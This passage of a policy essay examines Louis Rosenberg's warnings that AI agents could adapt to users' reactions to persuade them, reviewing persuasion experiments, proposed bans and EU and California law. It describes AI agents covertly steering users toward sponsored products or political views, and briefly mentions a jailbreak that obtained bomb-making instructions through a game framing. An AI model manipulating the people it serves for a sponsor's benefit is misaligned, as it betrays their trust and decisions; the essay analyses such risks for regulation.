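Researchers paid most of these people to take part in the conversation. Simon (2026), who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, accepts in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that AI persuades people in experiments, but argues that it is harder to get someone's attention in the first place, and harder still to shift a view they already hold. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter with AI costs $48 to $75 once the cost of reaching people is included, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The same budget would then persuade between 1.3 and 2.1 times as many voters. That would help a campaign, but it is a much smaller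 advantage than Rosenberg suggests when he compares AI agents to heat-seeking missiles.

Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After four and a half months, they could no longer detect any effect on donations. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in both Hackenburg studies, says it is unclear whether people would choose to have such long, fact-heavy conversations. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks AI probably doesn't yet beat professionals outside the laboratory, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI persuasion works in real-world settings.

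Simon's case is strongest for elections and weaker for shopping, where someone who asks an assistant which book to buy is already paying attention and may have no settled view. It also matters less if the effect on a shopper fades, since it only has to last until the customer pays. Even political views were less settled than his argument suggests, since 48% of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI. A personal assistant could also return to a subject every day, although nobody has tested whether repeated conversations make the effect last. The lack of real-world evidence is harder to interpret, because a company that finds a profitable sales method has little reason to publish it.

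### Rosenberg's forecasts and the products of 2026

In May 2024 Rosenberg was confident that conversational agents would "impact all our lives" within two to three years, or by May 2027 at the latest. This has largely come true as a forecast about people talking to AI. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, and Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro quote figures that put the share of American consumers who use generative AI to research and compare products at 30% to 45%.

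In early 2025, Rosenberg predicted more specifically that AI agents would become a new form of targeted media before the end of that year, able to optimize their influence on users. That was too early; in April 2026, Salvi and colleagues still described major companies as experimenting with sponsored content in AI conversations.

Several parts of the loop are nevertheless in use. Political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI agents to pursue their own goals in two-way text conversations with the public. The stored profile also exists. Since April 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past chats, and Meta announced that October that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalize the advertisements they see. Choosing advertisements based on past conversations is a form of the slow loop, but the agent itself need not persuade anyone.

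Wearable AI devices have spread more slowly than Rosenberg expected. He predicted in 2024 that assistants that see and hear their users' surroundings would be ubiquitous by 2030. According to Scientific American's *AI’s next battleground is your body*, Meta had sold more than two million pairs of its Ray-Ban smart glasses by early 2026, while Apple had shipped three billion iPhones. Humane, which made an AI pin, closed in early 2025. When the start-up Friend advertised an AI pendant on the New York subway, people wrote "surveillance tool" on the posters. Still, Amazon and Meta have bought makers of AI wearables, and OpenAI has confirmed that it is planning a device.

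Software that estimates emotion from a face or voice has been available since at least the release of GPT-4o, and companies sell headsets with heart-rate sensors. There is no public evidence that any company uses these readings to adjust a sales pitch while the customer is listening.

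## The rules Rosenberg proposes, existing law, and how others received the argument

Rosenberg wants regulators to act before companies start reading customers' faces during sales pitches. His central demand has not changed since 2023, but the accompanying rules he proposes have become stricter.

In the workshop paper, Rosenberg asked regulators to consider, at a minimum, banning platforms from "closing the loop" around users for persuasive purposes, for example by tracking their emotional reactions in real time through the voice, the face or other biometrics. Three months later, in his essay for CEPA, he wanted to bar persuasive systems from using people's verbal reactions too. That is a far bigger restriction, because a sales agent that cannot use a customer's words cannot answer his questions and can only recite a script.

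In May 2024, Rosenberg called in VentureBeat for a ban or very strict limits on interactive conversational advertising, which he described as the "gateway drug" to conversational propaganda and misinformation. In his chapter on augmented reality, he writes that agents skilled at getting customers to spend more are no threat to society, but that the same tactics could spread propaganda on a large scale. An advertising ban would remove the main commercial reason to develop these tactics, though a government could still develop them for itself.

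In 2025 Rosenberg asked for agents to state their objectives up front and to have no access to personal data that could help them sway the user. The chapter, also from 2025, has his longest list of rules. Platforms could follow what wearers do but not keep the data, and would have to tell wearers whenever their emotional or physical reactions are being monitored. Virtual products placed in a scene as advertising would have to look different from real ones, perhaps by glowing or shimmering. A virtual spokesperson would have to look different from a real person and name its sponsor.

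Rosenberg would also ban agents from copying a user's face, voice or mannerisms. He cites research showing that people trust an AI-generated face more when it contains a small share of their own features, probably because it looks like family. This ban would be easier to enforce than the one on loops, since an inspector could compare the agent's face with the user's without knowing what the agent was trying to achieve. For agents that match a user's speech rhythm or gestures, Rosenberg wants heavy regulation rather than a ban, because this could also help a tutor build rapport. But he also wants to ban copying "speech patterns", and it isn't clear how that differs from matching speech rhythm.

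Another proposal targets the slow loop. In *Conversational Agents And the Ethical Risks of Human Manipulation*, written for the XR Guild, an association of virtual and augmented reality professionals, Rosenberg suggests banning the storage of data about which conversational styles and persuasive tactics work on each person. Read literally, this ban would stop an assistant from remembering that a user likes short answers, or a tutor from remembering that a pupil learns better from diagrams. The ban needs an exception for data that serves the user's own purposes.

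In 2023 Rosenberg proposed banning feedback loops only when their purpose was persuasion. The rule he proposed in January 2026 would allow agents to influence users through such loops only in medicine, health and education, when the user requests it and consents case by case. He also wants every agent to disclose when it is speaking for a sponsor, but would prefer to ban conversational advertising entirely.

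### Finding a loop inside a chatbot

Almost every conversation with a chatbot is a loop in the engineering sense, so enforcing the ban requires showing that the loop's purpose is persuasion. How hard this is to show depends on how the company built the agent.

The easiest system to inspect is one with a separate part for persuading, like the reply-picking model in the 2025 persuasion study, because an inspector could look at what that part was trained to predict. Although nobody can inspect a human salesman's motives this way, Kenton and colleagues point out that researchers often have access to a language agent's objective function, the quantity it is trained to maximize.

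A general-purpose model may have no separate part for persuasion. In the eBook experiment, the researchers only had to instruct the chatbot to promote certain books. The same model could have given neutral advice under a different instruction. A regulator would need to see the hidden instructions, the advertising contracts and a sample of conversations, so the law would have to require companies to keep them.

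The hardest case is an agent that nobody told to persuade. Suppose a car dealer trains its assistant on past conversations that ended in a sale. The dealer could say it was rewarding good advice, since satisfied customers buy. A regulator could send testers who need the same kind of car but object to the agent's suggestion for different reasons, such as price, size or safety. If the agent changes its argument each time but always recommends the same car, it may be pursuing an influence objective. But that car may simply be the best choice, so other testers would need to ask for a very different kind of car.

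Rosenberg's ban could also prohibit conversations he would presumably want to allow. For example, an AI assistant might warn a man who is about to send his savings to a caller claiming to be from his bank. If he replies that the caller knew his account number, the assistant might explain how fraudsters get such numbers. It would then be adapting to his reactions to change his decision, although he never asked it to, and fraud is not a medical or educational matter. Under the January 2026 rule, the assistant could perhaps warn him once but could not answer his objection.

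A ban on conversational advertising would not affect this assistant. It would also be easier to enforce, because advertisers' payments leave records. It would be weaker against political persuasion, because a party or foreign state can run its own agent without buying advertising.

The rule against emotion tracking is even easier to check, because an inspector can see whether an app analyses the user's face or voice. But the AI in the largest persuasion experiments used only text, so this rule would not affect the kind of AI persuasion for which there is the most evidence.

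### Whether it is enough to tell the user

Disclosure is the mildest of Rosenberg's remedies and the easiest to write into law, but much depends on what the agent has to disclose. Telling people that they are talking to an AI might even help the persuader, since participants in Tomaino's studies argued back less when they believed they were talking to one. Naming the sponsor seems more useful, but in the eBook experiment a clear label and a warning made little difference to how many people chose the sponsored books.

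*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) studies an interface that exposes an agent's manipulative tactics during a conversation. Users may recognize that an agent is manipulative and still follow its advice, or reject its framing without noticing the manipulation, so the number who notice is a poor measure of how many are protected. The study recommends checking separately whether users trust the agent less, keep to their own judgement, get the agent to stop or leave the conversation.

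It also describes the danger of a "protective honeypot", an interface whose warnings reassure people that it is safe to continue. An agent that names its sponsor could have the same effect by seeming honest. Sometimes the safest thing is to leave and ask someone else, which is harder when the agent is an assistant the user wears all day.

*Chatbots Are Not People*, a 2023 publication by the American consumer group Public Citizen, takes a similar view of disclosure. It warns that people who know they are talking to a machine can still become "psychologically entangled" with it. The group asks for repeated reminders that the user is talking to an AI, and wants persuasive systems to disclose their aims. Disclosure is still worth requiring, because a user who doesn't know about a sponsor cannot discount what the agent says. But the evidence gives Rosenberg some reason to prefer an advertising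 ban.

### Keeping knowledge of human weaknesses out of AI

In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* (Noema magazine, November 2025), the law professor Martin Skladany proposes intervening before anyone gives an agent a goal. He calls for "datarails", legal limits on what companies may train AI on. These would exclude research in neuroscience and behavioural economics, including work on loss aversion, herd behaviour and anchoring (the influence of the first number people hear on their later judgements).

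Skladany argues that companies can check a training set before using it but cannot foresee every way around a rule about what a chatbot may say. He mentions a hacker who got bomb-making instructions from ChatGPT by telling it he wanted to play a game. To enforce the datarails, AI companies would document what they had left out and give inspectors random samples of their data. Governments would also try to extract the forbidden knowledge from finished models, and could pay hackers who succeeded. Skladany would consider exceptions for medical research and specialized educational tools.

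This has a clear advantage over Rosenberg's ban because a regulator would not need to prove what a conversation was for. Rosenberg worries about companies training agents on sales tactics and psychology, so the two remedies could work together.

Skladany admits that AI might discover human weaknesses by itself from the way people communicate, but thinks this is no excuse for doing nothing. The problem is bigger than he allows, because ordinary text is full of persuasion. A model can learn from thousands of advertisements that "only two left" sells things without ever reading about loss aversion. An agent in a slow loop can learn from its own customers, even without the advertisements. The experiments also give little reason to think that AI's persuasiveness comes from psychological theory. The number of factual claims mattered more, and a list of manipulative tactics hardly helped the agents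 that Sabour and colleagues tested.

Skladany cites China's removal of discussion of Tiananmen Square from its internet as proof that filtering can work. Manipulation is harder to filter, because no list of words will find every passage in which someone exploits a fear of missing out, whereas a censor can search for a place and a date. Filtering would also hurt users, because a model that knew nothing about anchoring could not warn a shopper that the crossed-out price is there to make the real one look cheap.

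### What the EU's AI Act covers

When Rosenberg wrote his CEPA essay, the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. He complained that the draft addressed the problem only peripherally, for example by limiting real-time biometric sensing, and did not directly mention conversational AI. He overlooked or discounted the European Parliament's recent vote, on 14 June 2023, to extend the draft's ban on subliminal techniques to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", which can include things a chatbot says.

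The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), kept this ban but attached several conditions. According to Algolia's *Article 5*, a searchable copy of the provisionally agreed text, the ban applies only when a technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must also appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

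This partly answers Rosenberg's complaint. The ban applies to conversation without naming it, and a regulator doesn't have to find a feedback loop. A distorting effect is enough, so a company can't escape the ban by saying it never meant to distort anyone's behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that the ban can apply even when people know a technique is subliminal, if they cannot resist it, so telling them about it would not necessarily make it legal.

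The conditions also make the ban narrower than Rosenberg's, which would cover the loop however little harm it did. One customer can rarely prove that he would have decided differently, though a regulator could compare people who used a sponsored chatbot with people who used a neutral one, as the eBook experiment did. The harm condition is harder to meet. The man in the coffeehouse might have a case if the simulated couple led him to borrow heavily for a car he didn't need, but a reader whom an agent steers towards a sponsored novel has lost very little, even if the agent does the same to a million others.

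The Act only partly restricts emotion tracking. It bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and treats it as high-risk elsewhere. A shop could therefore analyse a customer's face during a sales pitch if it told him and met the requirements for high-risk systems. These rules concern biometric data, so they do not cover an agent that infers a customer's mood from what he types.

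Several organizations and individuals asked the EU to widen this ban. The European Commission answered in May, in its *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), that it saw no immediate need because there was no empirical evidence that the high-risk rules were insufficient. Such evidence could hardly have existed, since those rules had not yet begun to apply. The Commission also rejected proposals to ban voice clones in consumer AI and AI-generated personas in political messaging, both of which are close to Rosenberg's virtual spokesperson. It promised to monitor AI companions.

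Two months later, the EU did extend its list of bans. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists these as the only new prohibitions and says the law also postpones the high-risk rules. The Commission had proposed a delay until December 2027 at the latest.

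The Act's ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum reported in early 2026 that no authority had announced any action over the Act's prohibited practices. The Forum says authorities could enforce the prohibitions from August 2025, while the Commission says the enforcement rules apply only from August 2026.

The Act also requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. It doesn't require them to disclose the sponsor or the influence objective, which are what Rosenberg most wants the agent to reveal. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive fills some of this gap, since it can treat hiding the commercial intent of a sales pitch as misleading.

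### California's two chatbot laws

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, applies to bots that conceal what they are to deceive people into buying something or voting a certain way. It is closer to Rosenberg's subject than the EU's disclosure duty because it specifically covers sales and elections. But a bot that clearly identifies itself as a bot complies, no matter how it tries to persuade people.

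The state's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026 and covers systems that meet a user's social needs. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. The law excludes bots that only provide customer service, so it would not cover many sales agents. Neither law stops an agent from using people's reactions to persuade them or requires it to name a sponsor.

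### How others have used the argument

There is no sign that Rosenberg influenced any of these laws. The EU's first draft included a ban on subliminal manipulation in 2021, two years before his paper, and California's bot law is even older.

Public Citizen has made the most visible use of Rosenberg's argument. Its 2023 report quotes his view that conversational AI is the most efficient way to manipulate people with AI, and repeats his comparison with heat-seeking missiles. It also recommends a ban on "counterfeit humans" in commercial transactions. But the report cites Rosenberg as an expert and largely accepts his prediction, without examining whether a feedback loop would make an agent as persuasive as he expects.

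Most other signs of interest are publications of Rosenberg's own work. The XR Guild published guidance he wrote, and he co-authored a 2023 white paper on the metaverse for Standards Australia. His January 2026 essay appeared in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* with more than 200 other replies to the same question, so its inclusion was not much of an endorsement. Detailed criticism of the 2023 paper is scarce. Simon, for example, questions how much AI persuasion matters in practice, not whether a ban on loops would work.

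Rosenberg has also used fiction to reach policymakers. In the XR Guild guidance and the augmented reality chapter, he recommends *Privacy Lost*, a 2023 short film about a family who wear AI glasses in a restaurant. The husband, wife and son each see a different virtual server, designed to appeal to them, who reads their expressions and gets them to order more. The film makes the idea easy to grasp, but because it is scripted, it isn't evidence that the technique works.

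Others have since given similar warnings. The University of Cambridge's *Coming AI-driven economy will sell your decisions before you take them* (December 2024) described an "intention economy" in which conversational agents covertly influence what people intend to do. Lachman (2026), in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, also uses the example of a car salesman. Rosenberg admires the salesman's skill at adapting his pitch, whereas Lachman says the customer at least knows the salesman wants his money and can walk away.

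*AI Agents Will Be Manipulation Engines* (Crawford, 2024), a WIRED essay that doesn't mention Rosenberg, is the closest parallel to his argument. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, also expects personal agents to win people's trust by being charming and useful while serving companies' interests. But she attributes their power to how the system is designed, including the data it learned from and the commercial pressures on its makers. An agent could shape what its user reads and buys in this way without measuring the user's reactions, so Rosenberg's ban on feedback loops would not affect it.
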